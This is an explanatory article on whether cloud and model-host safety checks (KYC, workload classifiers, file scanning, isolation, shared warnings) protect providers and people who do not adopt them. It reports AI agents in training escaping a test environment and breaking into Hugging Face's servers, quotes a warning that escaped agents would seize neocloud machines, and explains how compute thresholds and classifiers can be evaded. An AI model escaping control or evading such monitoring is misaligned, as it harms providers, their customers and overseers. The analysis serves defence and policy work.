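# Shared safety checks at cloud and compute providers, and whether they protect those who do not adopt them

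## Cloud providers, model hosts and the people their checks affect

Companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), run AI models for others or distribute model files can check how people use what they supply. A cloud company can ask new customers for proof of identity and a purpose, a practice known in banking as know-your-customer (KYC). It can also look for signs that a rented machine is attacking other machines. A site that distributes models can refuse to carry one built to produce sexual images of a real person. A company that runs a given check is an adopter of that check, and one that does not is a non-adopter. Much of this checking is voluntary, and the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes the industry's own efforts on cloud security as fragmented, with no public accountability for the companies involved.

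Suppose a cloud company refuses to rent sixteen graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) to a customer because his documents do not match his payment card, so he tries another company. If that company requires the same documents, he may give up. If it requires only a card number, he has the GPUs by the evening, and whoever he meant to harm is no safer than before. The first company's check keeps him off its own machines, but whether it protects anyone else depends on which other companies he can still turn to and on which people are being considered.

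### From the AI developer to the public

Most people who use an AI product never deal with the company that owns the machines running it, and that company is often not the developer. According to *AI Chip Owners*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of who holds the world's AI chips, OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google.

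Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, and analysts often include Oracle. They rent out AI chips alongside storage, databases and other computing services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe, are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI work. The research firm Omdia (2026) studied 50 neoclouds and found that some began in bitcoin mining, content distribution or web hosting. Of the 50, 43% were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps, and over a third minimised their contractual liability.

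Some companies sell a model's output instead of a machine. The customer sends a request, and the company runs it through a model and returns the result. Fireworks does this, and so do the hyperscalers, which offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Those files usually come from a model host, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores and distributes them.

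One product can involve all of these companies. A developer trains a model on a hyperscaler's chips and uploads the file to a model host. Another company downloads it, runs it on GPUs rented from a neocloud, and sells the output to the maker of a phone app. Every company in that chain except the developer and the app maker is a provider, and each can see different things. The cloud companies know who pays for the account and how heavily the machines are used. The company running the model can read the requests. The model host can inspect the file but can't see what people do with it after downloading it.

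In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using compute providers as a checking point for AI regulation. They gave providers four roles: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records that policymakers can use, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. The proposal relies on providers being able to tell what type of job a customer is running (such as large-scale training, or inference, which means running a finished model) and how much computing power it has used. They can do this with non-confidential information that they largely already have. The case study was Executive Order 14110, under which the United States had begun to introduce record-keeping requirements for providers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

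Heim and colleagues had legal obligations in mind, and they thought internationalisation would be key to making them work. A law binds every provider in its territory, but the effect of voluntary checks depends heavily on which companies adopt them and how much of the market those companies hold.

### Counting companies and counting capacity

Three companies take most of the revenue from cloud infrastructure services. Synergy Research Group put the world market at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year, with AWS holding 26%, Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy's figures in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) give Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI) 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each. SpaceX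 and Anthropic both develop AI and now sell cloud services, so the same company can be one provider's customer and another's competitor.

Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, put the neoclouds' combined share of the market at just 5% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Річний обсяг продажу світового хмарного ринку перевищив пів трильйона доларів* (2026), a Ukrainian trade report. He added that their share of the AI-focused segments was much larger. They are also moving up the rankings, and by the second quarter nine of them were among the 40 largest cloud providers, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). Only about a third of cloud revenue comes from AI-specific services, so a company's share of the whole market is a rough guide to its share of rented AI computing.

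Chip ownership is a closer measure, though also imperfect. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Meta has no cloud division, and Google uses many of its chips for its own models and products, so a check on cloud customers does not cover that computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the capacity therefore serves other purposes and lesser-known customers.

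Counting companies gives a very different picture. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests and rates GPU clouds, tracked 124 of them in October 2024. By September 2026 it tracked 323, according to *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which reviewed 77 and awarded medals to 19. The list includes both hyperscalers and neoclouds.

Most of those companies are tiny. When SemiAnalysis published its first ratings in March 2025, it rated 26 of the 169 companies it tracked and expected them to cover 90% of the GPU rental market by volume. If only those 26 had adopted a check, 15% of companies would have been adopters, but the check would have applied to about 90% of rented GPUs. Adoption by only the other 143 would have meant 85% of companies and about 10% of GPUs. Coverage is the share of relevant activity or capacity that passes through a check. Later that year, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos,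 Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 of 209 companies and reported that they made up 95% of the market by volume. The other 125 companies, three-fifths of the list, shared about 5%.

Even that list overstates how many independent suppliers there are. It includes brokers and aggregators, as Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* points out, and some of these own few or no machines. Nanos and colleagues looked up who owned the internet addresses of machines they had rented from smaller providers, and the owner was often Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS. Capacity also moves the other way, since Microsoft rents some from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. Reselling makes it harder to say whom a provider's checks cover. If Oracle verifies the identity of everyone who rents from it directly, it learns the reseller's name but not the name of the reseller's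 customer, unless the reseller asks as well.

What counts as "relevant" in the definition also depends on the kind of misuse. Some misuse needs a large cluster for weeks, which few companies can supply, while other misuse needs a single GPU for an afternoon, which almost any of the 323 could supply. A check that covers 95% of all rented GPUs might cover nearly all of the first kind and much less of the second, particularly if people who expect to fail the check seek out the other 5%.

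### Four groups outside an adopter

Strictly speaking, a non-adopter is a provider, but people arguing about who gains from a check tend to use the term for four groups with different interests.

The most literal non-adopter is a provider that doesn't run the check. Suppose a hyperscaler notices that one of its customers is trying to break into a small neocloud, and closes the account. The neocloud is safer without having run a check of its own. But this does not help a woman whose photographs one of the neocloud's own customers is turning into fake nudes.

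The next group is that provider's customers, who keep their data and run their products on its systems. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, thought these customers increasingly shared the complacency of the neoclouds they trust. Customers of companies that run models are exposed too. A breach at Fireworks in late 2026 hit the software companies Cursor and Notion and the ride-hailing company Uber, according to Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*. A rival with excellent defences would have protected its own customers from such a breach, but not those three. An intermediary can sometimes do more for this group. In the same weeks OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to companies running models, delisted 125 services that promised to keep no customer data, amid findings that some providers were breaking that promise. This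 helped customers who buy through the marketplace and want their requests kept private, but it would not help the target of an extortion gang.

That target, say a hospital, is a third party, meaning a person or organisation that is neither the provider nor its customer. If a KYC check stops the gang from renting the machines it needs and the gang gives up, the hospital is safe, although it has no contract with any cloud company and may never learn of the danger. If the gang goes to a neocloud without the check, the hospital is in as much danger as before and the neocloud has a new paying customer. This move is usually called displacement, and in this case the interests of the non-adopting provider conflict with those of the hospital.

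People whose likeness or data someone misuses are also third parties, but the checks that help them are often different. A model host that removes a model made to imitate an actress's face makes it harder for strangers to produce fake pictures of her, but does nothing for the hospital. Identity checks on GPU renters would help her much less, because many image models can run on an ordinary home computer.

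Spillover protection is how much an adopter's check reduces harm to people outside the adopter. The same check can protect one group of these people a lot and another not at all.

### Public goods and herd immunity

Nobody can be excluded from some of this protection, and one person's use of it does not reduce another's. Economists call goods with these features public goods. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the example of eradicating a disease. They contrast public goods with club goods such as satellite networks, whose owners can keep outsiders out, and with common goods such as ocean fish stocks, which are open to everyone but depleted by each catch.

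Cloud security includes more than one of these kinds of good. The barriers between customers who share a cluster protect only those who rent space on it, so they are a club good. A fall in the number of extortion gangs that can rent machines anywhere is closer to a public good. It benefits a hospital whether or not the hospital pays, and the hospital's safety does not make a clinic less safe unless the gangs switch from hospitals to clinics. Because nobody can be excluded, a provider can benefit from other companies' checks without paying for its own, and the people a check protects cannot decline it.

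Herd immunity is a familiar example of people benefiting from precautions that others take. When enough of a population is immune to an infection, each sick person meets too few people who can still catch it to keep an outbreak going. People without immunity are then fairly safe too, because the infection seldom reaches them. By analogy, once enough providers run a check, the providers that don't run it, and the people around them, would also be safe. The analogy holds only if several conditions are met.

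The harm would have to spread from one provider to the next, and an escaped AI agent may be one that could. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* reported that in September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that the next AI agents to escape control would try "taking over a neocloud to run more copies". He wanted neoclouds to strengthen their security and companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them, and the head of the security firm Palo Alto Networks offered to do so. An agent that captured one provider's machines could use them to attack another provider, much as an infected person infects a neighbour. The customer with the mismatched documents is a different sort of problem, because letting him into one cloud does not create more customers like him.

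The check would also have to stop the adopter from passing the harm on. A vaccine that prevents symptoms but leaves people infectious does little to protect those around them. Similarly, good backups may help a provider recover quickly from an intrusion, but they don't stop the intruder from using its machines to attack others in the meantime.

For a check to protect those who do not adopt it, the customers it refuses would have to stay blocked. Unlike a virus that lands on an immune person, a refused customer can use a search engine and a list of 323 companies to look for a more susceptible one.

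Finally, the adopters would have to be spread through the market so that the harm keeps reaching them. Measles can break out in a school where few children are vaccinated even when the national vaccination rate is high. Non-adopting providers may cluster in the same way if they share resellers, software or the kind of customer that large cloud providers turn away.

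## The checks and how many providers run them

A provider can run one check well and neglect another, so adoption has to be counted separately for each check. Hugging Face, for example, scans the files that users upload, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was training escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Providers can check who their customers are, what kind of work runs on their machines, whether model files contain dangerous code, and whether a model breaks their content rules. They can also keep customers apart on shared equipment and warn other companies about abuse.

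### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require KYC for the very largest users of computing power. A provider would first have to work out who those users are. It already bills by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour), and from that it can estimate how many calculations a customer has made:

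calculations = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × the chip's top speed × the share of that speed actually reached

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 calculations. A chip that can do 10^15 calculations a second, running at 40% of that speed, does 1.44 × 10^18 calculations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 calculations take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days. A customer using sixteen such chips for a month would use about one six-thousandth of those chip-hours.

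Orders on the scale of the threshold usually go through a sales team, so the provider often knows about them in advance. For customers whose use grows gradually, the provider would keep a running total and set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Anyone who reached the threshold without completing KYC would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more.

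The KYC process resembles a bank's checks on a company account. The provider collects the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors. It identifies everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it, and compares this information with government registers and lists of restricted companies. The customer also explains what the computing power is for. If the customer is a reseller, the provider may check who rents from it, which would partly close the gap that resellers create.

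After that, the provider watches for changes in how customers use the machines, such as when a customer who said it would run a finished model starts doing what looks like training. The provider would report customers to the government if they fit a high-risk profile, for instance because the source of their money is unknown. It could also refuse them or cut them off.

Customers could get past this check because a provider can't easily verify a stated purpose without looking at the customer's data, and shell companies can hide the real owners. Heim and colleagues add that customers can fake much of the information providers collect, and that websites were already advertising AI-generated pictures of false identity documents in 2024. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some models needing much less computing power than the threshold raise concerns about biological weapons or cyberattacks, but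 they left those to other safeguards. An extortion gang with sixteen GPUs would never reach the threshold, though it might face the light identity check that Egan and Heim suggested for all customers alongside the full one.

The evidence on adoption is best for companies that sell access to models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and AWS's Bedrock. All four link requests to an authenticated account and keep records that let them trace a request back. Ansari distinguishes this from full KYC, because a login shows which account sent a request but not necessarily who was using it. Anthropic asks for identity documents in some cases. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but lets approved customers exclude their content from them because many business customers want confidentiality.

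For companies that rent out GPUs, the evidence is thinner. Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of large and small providers, including AWS, CoreWeave and Lambda, and found that they commonly collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. Collecting these details doesn't mean that providers verify them. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would make identity checks compulsory, but it was still a proposal in March 2025. These sources don't show what share of neoclouds verify their customers' identity or trace who owns those customers.

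### Classifying what the machines are doing

Heim and colleagues examined what a provider's records reveal about a customer's work. Billing records show how many chips a customer has, how they are connected and for how long, and the customer has almost no way to falsify them. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network suggest large-scale training. Power use, traffic between machines, and readings of how hard each chip and its memory are working help narrow down the type of work further. Training tends to keep the chips steadily busy with little internet traffic, while inference is usually more variable.

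The proposed procedure is fairly simple. The provider lists the hardware set-ups big enough to train an advanced model and records what known jobs look like on them. It then asks each customer who wants such a set-up what the work will be, compares the answer with the readings, and follows up where the two don't match.

Heim and colleagues held six interviews with commercial providers of different sizes between October 2023 and February 2024, and learned that providers often already collect these readings to improve their service. Bare metal is the difficult case because the customer rents the whole machine and controls all its software, so the provider gets few readings from inside it. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI developers rent bare-metal clusters from neoclouds and generally give the operator read-only access to their systems. A neocloud may therefore know least about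 some of its largest customers, though it still has its billing, power and network data.

Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT, covering ten types of AI model. They cautioned that researchers in studies of this kind mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

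Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, noted in April that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their classifier used nine readings taken from each GPU once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training, so a provider with 10,000 non-training jobs would have around 300 false alarms to investigate.

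They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to handle them. Against the hardest disguises it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Disguises usually make the customer's work slower or more expensive, which matters a lot to someone spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run and much less to someone with a small job.

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of work a machine is running. A machine that makes fake nudes and one that makes birthday cards are both doing inference, and their power readings may look the same. Classification helps enforce rules about large training runs and catch customers who lie about them.

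Ansari's April paper rates workload classification as ready to use where customers cooperate. The interviews show that many providers have the data, but not whether they use classification to look for forbidden work. In his later survey, Ansari found no company offering customers a breakdown of the types of inference that their models perform.

### Scanning model files

Opening a model file can be risky. Many models come as pickle files, which store Python objects and can run code on the computer that loads them. Others come with separate Python files, which the user's software runs if the user agrees to trust them. Attackers have used such files to steal passwords and take control of computers.

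*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared the protections at five model hosts as of October 2025, using official documentation and, where it was public, the hosts' own software. Only Hugging Face ran comprehensive automated scanning. Each upload there triggers a search for known malware, dangerous pickle files and passwords left in by mistake, and scanners from outside security companies add their results. A label on each file shows users whether it passed.

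Maintainers review each contribution to OpenMMLab, a small collection of computer-vision models. OpenMMLab, ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub documented no automated scanning, though a host could be scanning without publicising it. None of the five isolates a model's custom code when someone loads the model.

Only one of the five hosts, Hugging Face, runs the checks, but it held about 2.1 million of the roughly 2.4 million model repositories on these sites. A repository is a folder with a model and its supporting files. By this count, coverage is 89%. Among repositories with custom code, Hugging Face's share is 80%. OpenCSG has copied many repositories from other sites, which inflates the total. The figures also count a popular model the same as one that nobody downloads, and they leave out other hosts such as Civitai.

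The scans also miss things, because they look for known patterns and the common tools concentrate on the saved model rather than the code that comes with it. Siddiq and colleagues ran four tools of the kind Hugging Face uses on their collection of repositories with custom code, and the tools found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. However, Semgrep, a general code analyser, flagged 1,691 of Hugging Face's 36,697 repositories with custom code, most often for unsafe ways of loading data. Most of the flagged code is probably careless programming, and the finding does not show that anyone planted it. But an attacker could exploit some of it, and an "ok" label on a file does not cover this risk.

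A scan most directly benefits whoever downloads the file. If that is a company with millions of users, those users benefit too. In the July break-in, however, the host was in danger before anyone had downloaded anything. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents uploaded files that exploited Hugging Face's own dataset-processing service to run the agents' code.

### Rules about which models to carry

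A model that makes fake nudes of an actress can pass every malware scan. A host that wants to keep such models off its site needs a rule against them and a way to find them. The host can check a model's name, description and sample pictures, and can run the model to look at its output. It can then refuse, restrict or remove the model.

OpenMMLab's maintainers check every model before publication, which works for a small collection. They had only 16 repositories when Siddiq and colleagues counted. Hugging Face receives thousands of new models a day, too many for people to review individually, so a host of that size has to rely mostly on automated screening and on complaints about published models. OpenCSG lets anyone upload and combines community guidelines with optional moderation. Hugging Face also gives some accounts a verified badge, which confirms the organisation behind the account but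 not the safety of its models.

An uploader can get around a rule by giving the model a vague name and harmless sample pictures. Taking a model down does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and someone may upload one elsewhere.

Companies that run models for others can enforce content rules more closely, because they handle every request. Ansari's survey found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all offer filters that block certain outputs. These filters matter especially for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, but retraining would not remove a filter that runs separately on the provider's servers.

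A company that only rents out machines has less information about what its customers run. Heim and colleagues judged that such a company could not block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. It can close the account if it learns some other way that the customer is using the model.

Adoption is hardest to estimate for this check. The comparison of five hosts covered dangerous code, and a host that never scans for malware may still forbid sexual images of real people. The effectiveness of a host's written rule also depends on how quickly the host removes models that break it, which a count of hosts with rules would not show.

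### Keeping customers apart and patching software

Cloud customers often share machines, networks and storage. Isolation stops one customer from reaching another's data, and patching fixes known flaws before somebody exploits them. A provider can do both without judging who a customer is or what they want.

From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and many others more lightly. They worked mainly from a customer's position. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions that had the necessary security fixes, checked the settings that isolate customers from each other, and interviewed providers and users about how the systems were built. They looked only for flaws that were already public, some of them for more than three years. To show that one customer could run commands in another's account, they used two accounts of their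 own.

On some systems they could see the names of other customers' machines, and on others they could read other customers' data. One provider's monitoring screen was supposed to show each customer only its own records, but the access key behind it could retrieve every customer's. Those exposed across the tests included banks, phone companies, universities and a national intelligence agency.

In the worst case, a provider had put several customers on the same control system and was running software more than two years out of date. One customer was a well-known company that sells the output of open-weight models, including through OpenRouter. An intruder could have read its users' requests and perhaps altered the answers. A user's coding agent might then have carried out a command hidden in an altered answer.

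Some systems held up better because they had a second barrier. Several times the testers broke out of a container (a lightweight way of separating programs on one machine) but were still inside a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and is harder to escape. They stopped there. Hyperscalers had lapses too. Azure passed several of the checks, but its Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum in both environments the testers examined.

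Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and gave each 90 days to fix it. All of them met the deadline, and the testers either checked each fix themselves or received written confirmation of it. The provider whose system exposed the intelligence agency's data fixed the problem in less than a week, while the one with the outdated control system needed months of reminders. When providers ignored them or became hostile, the testers informed customers and investors, and they say this worked every time.

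These cases don't give a failure rate for the industry. The 25 providers had agreed to supply clusters for testing, and companies that refuse may well be worse. The closest thing to an adoption figure is for patching. Only a handful of the neoclouds tested tracked security announcements automatically, and most of the rest installed fixes monthly or less often. The testers also knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, while Azure and Google Cloud offer six-figure sums for the most serious ones.

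### Warning other companies

A provider can run all the checks described so far on its own. A shared warning also lets it act on what another provider has seen. If a hyperscaler closes an account that was used to attack hospitals, it could share the customer's name, card details and IP addresses so that other providers recognise the customer when he applies to them.

Companies already share some information of this kind. Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers' privacy policies allow them to exchange records with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. But providers mostly use these records to avoid customers who won't pay, so a gang that pays its bills with a valid card may never appear in them.

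Competition law is one obstacle to going further, because it can restrict what rivals tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim wanted guidance for computing providers similar to a 2014 statement by the US competition authorities, which said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. They also pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers on both their lists without revealing the rest.

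Nvidia also tells companies in its early-notice programme about software security flaws before it publishes them, which gives the companies time to prepare fixes. Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join the programme. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But the three companies belong as AI developers, so their membership doesn't show that their cloud divisions tell each other, or any neocloud, about abusive accounts.

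In August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter calling for collective action on cyber defence. Anthropic and many other companies co-signed it. Nanos and colleagues thought the letter was mostly clichés.

Warnings can also come too late. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on 13 July. OpenAI found the stolen login details on 19 July and alerted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled them. A warning a week and a half earlier might have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI had not yet found the login details.

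### Splitting work across providers

If providers don't share information, a customer can get past a check by splitting the work among them. Bank customers have long done something similar, called structuring. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people who want to avoid a report break up their deposits.

A customer could divide a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 calculations equally among three providers that each apply a KYC threshold of 10^26. Each provider would see 4 × 10^25 calculations, or 40% of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the first of Egan and Heim's warnings. The run would go ahead without KYC even though all three providers had adopted the check and applied it correctly.

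Heim and colleagues thought it would be difficult to stay below the threshold by splitting a training run among providers when the model is one of the most advanced. A new generation typically needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above what the current generation needs, a developer of the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each, or more than twenty to avoid the 50% warnings. Few providers have that much capacity to rent out, and training across so many sites is slow and awkward. The argument is weaker for a run only slightly above the threshold, as in the example with three providers.

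A customer could also use the providers one after another, training for a month at each. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to track how fast a customer uses computing power as well as its total use. A month on 32,000 chips stays well under the threshold, but the number of chips is a sign of a large project. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* also recommends monitoring customers below the threshold to detect such splitting.

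Seferis and Fist base the conclusion of *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* on what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities. Rahman and Tajdari point out that such detection depends on each provider correctly classifying the work on its own machines. If one of three providers doesn't classify its work, or misclassifies work that has been disguised, the other two have information about only part of the activity. Somebody also has to combine the providers' data, and in his April paper Ansari identified the lack of combined data across providers as the main limitation of billing records.

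Smaller misuse may be split across providers without anyone planning it. A gang could write its messages with one company's model, rent machines for the attack from a second and store the stolen files with a third because each is cheap or convenient. The first provider sees business emails and the third sees encrypted files. Only the second is likely to notice an attack, and unless it warns the others, they have no reason to close the gang's accounts.

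| Check | Who runs it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| KYC | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS link requests to accounts, which falls short of full KYC; the share of neoclouds that verify identity is unknown | Names, owners, payment details, stated purpose and chip-hours |
| Workload classification | Many cloud providers collect the data; how many use it to look for forbidden work is unknown | The type and amount of computing, but not its purpose |
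| Scanning model files | Hugging Face, alone among five hosts compared in October 2025 | Known malware, dangerous pickle files and exposed passwords |
| Rules on models | Hosts, through review or moderation; companies that run models, through output filters | Hosts: names, descriptions, samples and files. Companies that run models: requests and outputs |
| Isolation and patching | All clouds to some degree, with serious gaps at some of the 25 providers tested in 2026 | Software versions, settings and what one customer can reach |
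| Shared warnings | Cloud providers, for fraud and credit risk; members of Nvidia's programme, for software flaws | Whatever another company has detected and chosen to pass on |

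## How one provider's check can protect people elsewhere

A provider that fixes a flaw in its own systems makes itself and its customers safer. Spillover protection leaves that gain out and counts only what happens to everyone else. To measure it, compare the harm outsiders can expect if the provider doesn't run the check with the harm they can expect if it does:

spillover protection = expected harm to outsiders without the check − expected harm to outsiders with it

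Both figures in the subtraction have to account for how attackers respond. Suppose hospitals can expect ten extortion attacks a year, and one cloud company's identity checks turn away the gangs behind four of them. If the gangs behind two of those attacks give up and the rest rent machines elsewhere, the spillover protection is two attacks a year, not four. If all the gangs rent elsewhere, it is zero. It could even be negative, for example if the gangs move to a provider that ignores complaints and can keep attacking for longer.

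### Outsiders with and without protection of their own

Some outsiders gain more than others from the same check. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) separates the gain to those who have their own protection from the gain to those who have none. In its model, many agents, which could be companies or single computers, are linked in a network, and each either pays for protection or goes without. An attack sometimes hits an unprotected agent directly. Any agent it hits may pass it on to its neighbours, and protected neighbours are less likely to catch it.

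Let γ be the share of agents with protection, p(0, γ) the chance that an unprotected agent suffers a loss, and p(1, γ) the chance that a protected one does. Lelarge defines two externalities, which is the economists' word for effects of a decision on people who did not make it:

public externality = p(0, 0) − p(0, γ)

private externality = p(0, 0) − p(1, γ)

The public externality is the fall in risk for agents without protection. The private externality is the fall in risk for protected agents, and part of it comes from their own protection. The part that comes from other agents' protection is p(1, 0) − p(1, γ), the difference in risk between a protected agent that is alone in having protection and one in a network where a share γ of agents has it.

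In one of Lelarge's examples, each agent has ten neighbours on average and an unprotected agent has a 1% chance of a direct hit. An agent catches the attack from an affected neighbour with a probability of 50% if it is unprotected and 10% if it is protected. His equations then give these chances of a loss:

| | Nobody else has protection | Half of the network has protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 99% | 98% |
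| Protected agent | 63% | 53% |

An agent's own protection cuts its risk by 36 percentage points, and its risk falls by another 10 points when half the network is protected too. An unprotected agent's risk falls by less than 2 points when half the network is protected, because protection this weak leaves many of its neighbours affected and it easily catches the attack from one of them. If protection were perfect, so that protected agents never caught the attack or passed it on, the unprotected agent's risk would fall further, to 89%.

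These figures come from equations, and nobody has measured their equivalents for cloud companies. Lelarge also assumes that attacks strike at random, which rules out displacement, where attackers move to less protected targets. His model therefore suits a computer worm better than a gang choosing where to rent machines.

### Four routes to people outside

A provider can stop harm at its source by closing an account that someone is using to attack hospitals, or by blocking a machine's connections to the outside. This fails if the attacker can start again elsewhere, or if the machine can still connect by a route the block does not cover.

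Many companies run the same software, so one repair can protect all of them. For example, JFrog's Artifactory program stores software packages and distributes them to a company's machines. After OpenAI reported flaws in it in 2026, JFrog released a fix for all its customers. Cloud customers got the fix automatically, while those running Artifactory on their own machines had to upgrade.

This fails for anyone who keeps the old version, and a model host has the same problem with copies people have already downloaded. It also fails if people find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a scheme to help open-source maintainers, acknowledged that finding flaws does not by itself protect users, and that many maintainers already have more reports to sort through than before. Finally, an attacker may have a second flaw that works as well as the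 one just repaired.

Warning others helps only if the warning arrives in time and they act on it. A public warning can also help attackers, because attackers and defenders read the description of a flaw on the same day, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Early-notice programmes like Nvidia's are meant to avoid this, but security staff told Nanos and colleagues that the head start may be disappearing. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, has made a similar argument. If an AI model finds a flaw, other people with the same model can probably find it too, so keeping it quiet for a few weeks achieves little.

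**Making the activity too costly.** Checks take up an attacker's time and money even when they don't stop him. Suppose an attack is worth $5,000 to a gang, which could carry it out through any of three providers at a cost of $1,000, $1,200 or $4,000. If the cheapest provider adopts a check that raises the gang's cost there to $6,000, the gang switches to the next cheapest and pays $200 more. It gives up only if the cost exceeds $5,000 at all three.

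The extra $200 would still deter a gang that expected to make only $1,100 from its attack, so one adopter can protect people from attacks that were barely worthwhile. It does little to stop more profitable attacks as long as one provider stays cheap. This protection also depends on attackers weighing the cost, which AI agents may not do.

### Checks on what comes in and what goes out

An incoming check stops harm from reaching the provider and its customers, while an outgoing check stops harm from spreading from the provider to others. Khouzani, Sen and Shroff (2012), in *An Analytical Approach to the Adoption of Asymmetric Bidirectional Firewalls*, included this difference in a model of internet service providers. Each provider decides whether to use a firewall, which filters network traffic and can be better at blocking attacks in one direction than in the other. An attack's chance of success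 depends on which of the two providers, the attacker's and the target's, have firewalls.

For a provider without a firewall, the result is simple:

successful attacks = attempted attacks × (1 − share of providers with a firewall × share of outgoing attacks a firewall blocks)

If half of the providers have firewalls that block 40% of outgoing attacks, a provider without one suffers 20% fewer successful attacks. If the firewalls block only incoming attacks, that provider suffers as many as before, even if every other provider has a firewall. Khouzani and colleagues proved that a provider's firewall benefits other providers, whether or not they have firewalls themselves, as long as it blocks some outgoing attacks.

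That result assumes that the number of attackers is fixed and that they don't change providers to avoid a firewall, so the model leaves out displacement, as Lelarge's does. It also assumes that captured machines don't attack anyone else. In Lelarge's model they do, so an incoming check also protects others, because an uncaptured machine can't pass the attack on. An incoming check therefore has a spillover when an intruder would have used the adopter's machines against other people.

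The six kinds of check can be sorted by the direction in which the harm would travel. KYC happens when a customer arrives, but it is mostly an outgoing check because it is usually meant to stop the customer from harming others.

| Check | Direction of the harm it stops | How it can protect people outside |
|---|---|---|
| KYC | Mostly outgoing; incoming if the customer would cheat the provider | Stops harm at its source; raises the attacker's costs |
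| Workload classification | Outgoing | Stops harm at its source |
| Scanning model files | Incoming if a file attacks the host; outgoing if it attacks whoever downloads it | Removes a shared file |
| Rules on models | Outgoing | Removes a shared file; output filters stop harm at its source |
| Isolation and patching | Mostly incoming; limits on outbound connections are outgoing | Denies intruders a base; outbound limits stop harm at its source |
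| Shared warnings | Depends on what the recipient does with them | Warns others |

Isolation is the hardest to classify because it includes measures that benefit different people. Barriers between customers mainly benefit the provider's existing users, while a rule against connecting a machine to the internet benefits people who have nothing to do with the provider. A company can do one well and the other poorly.

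### How OpenAI's agents got out

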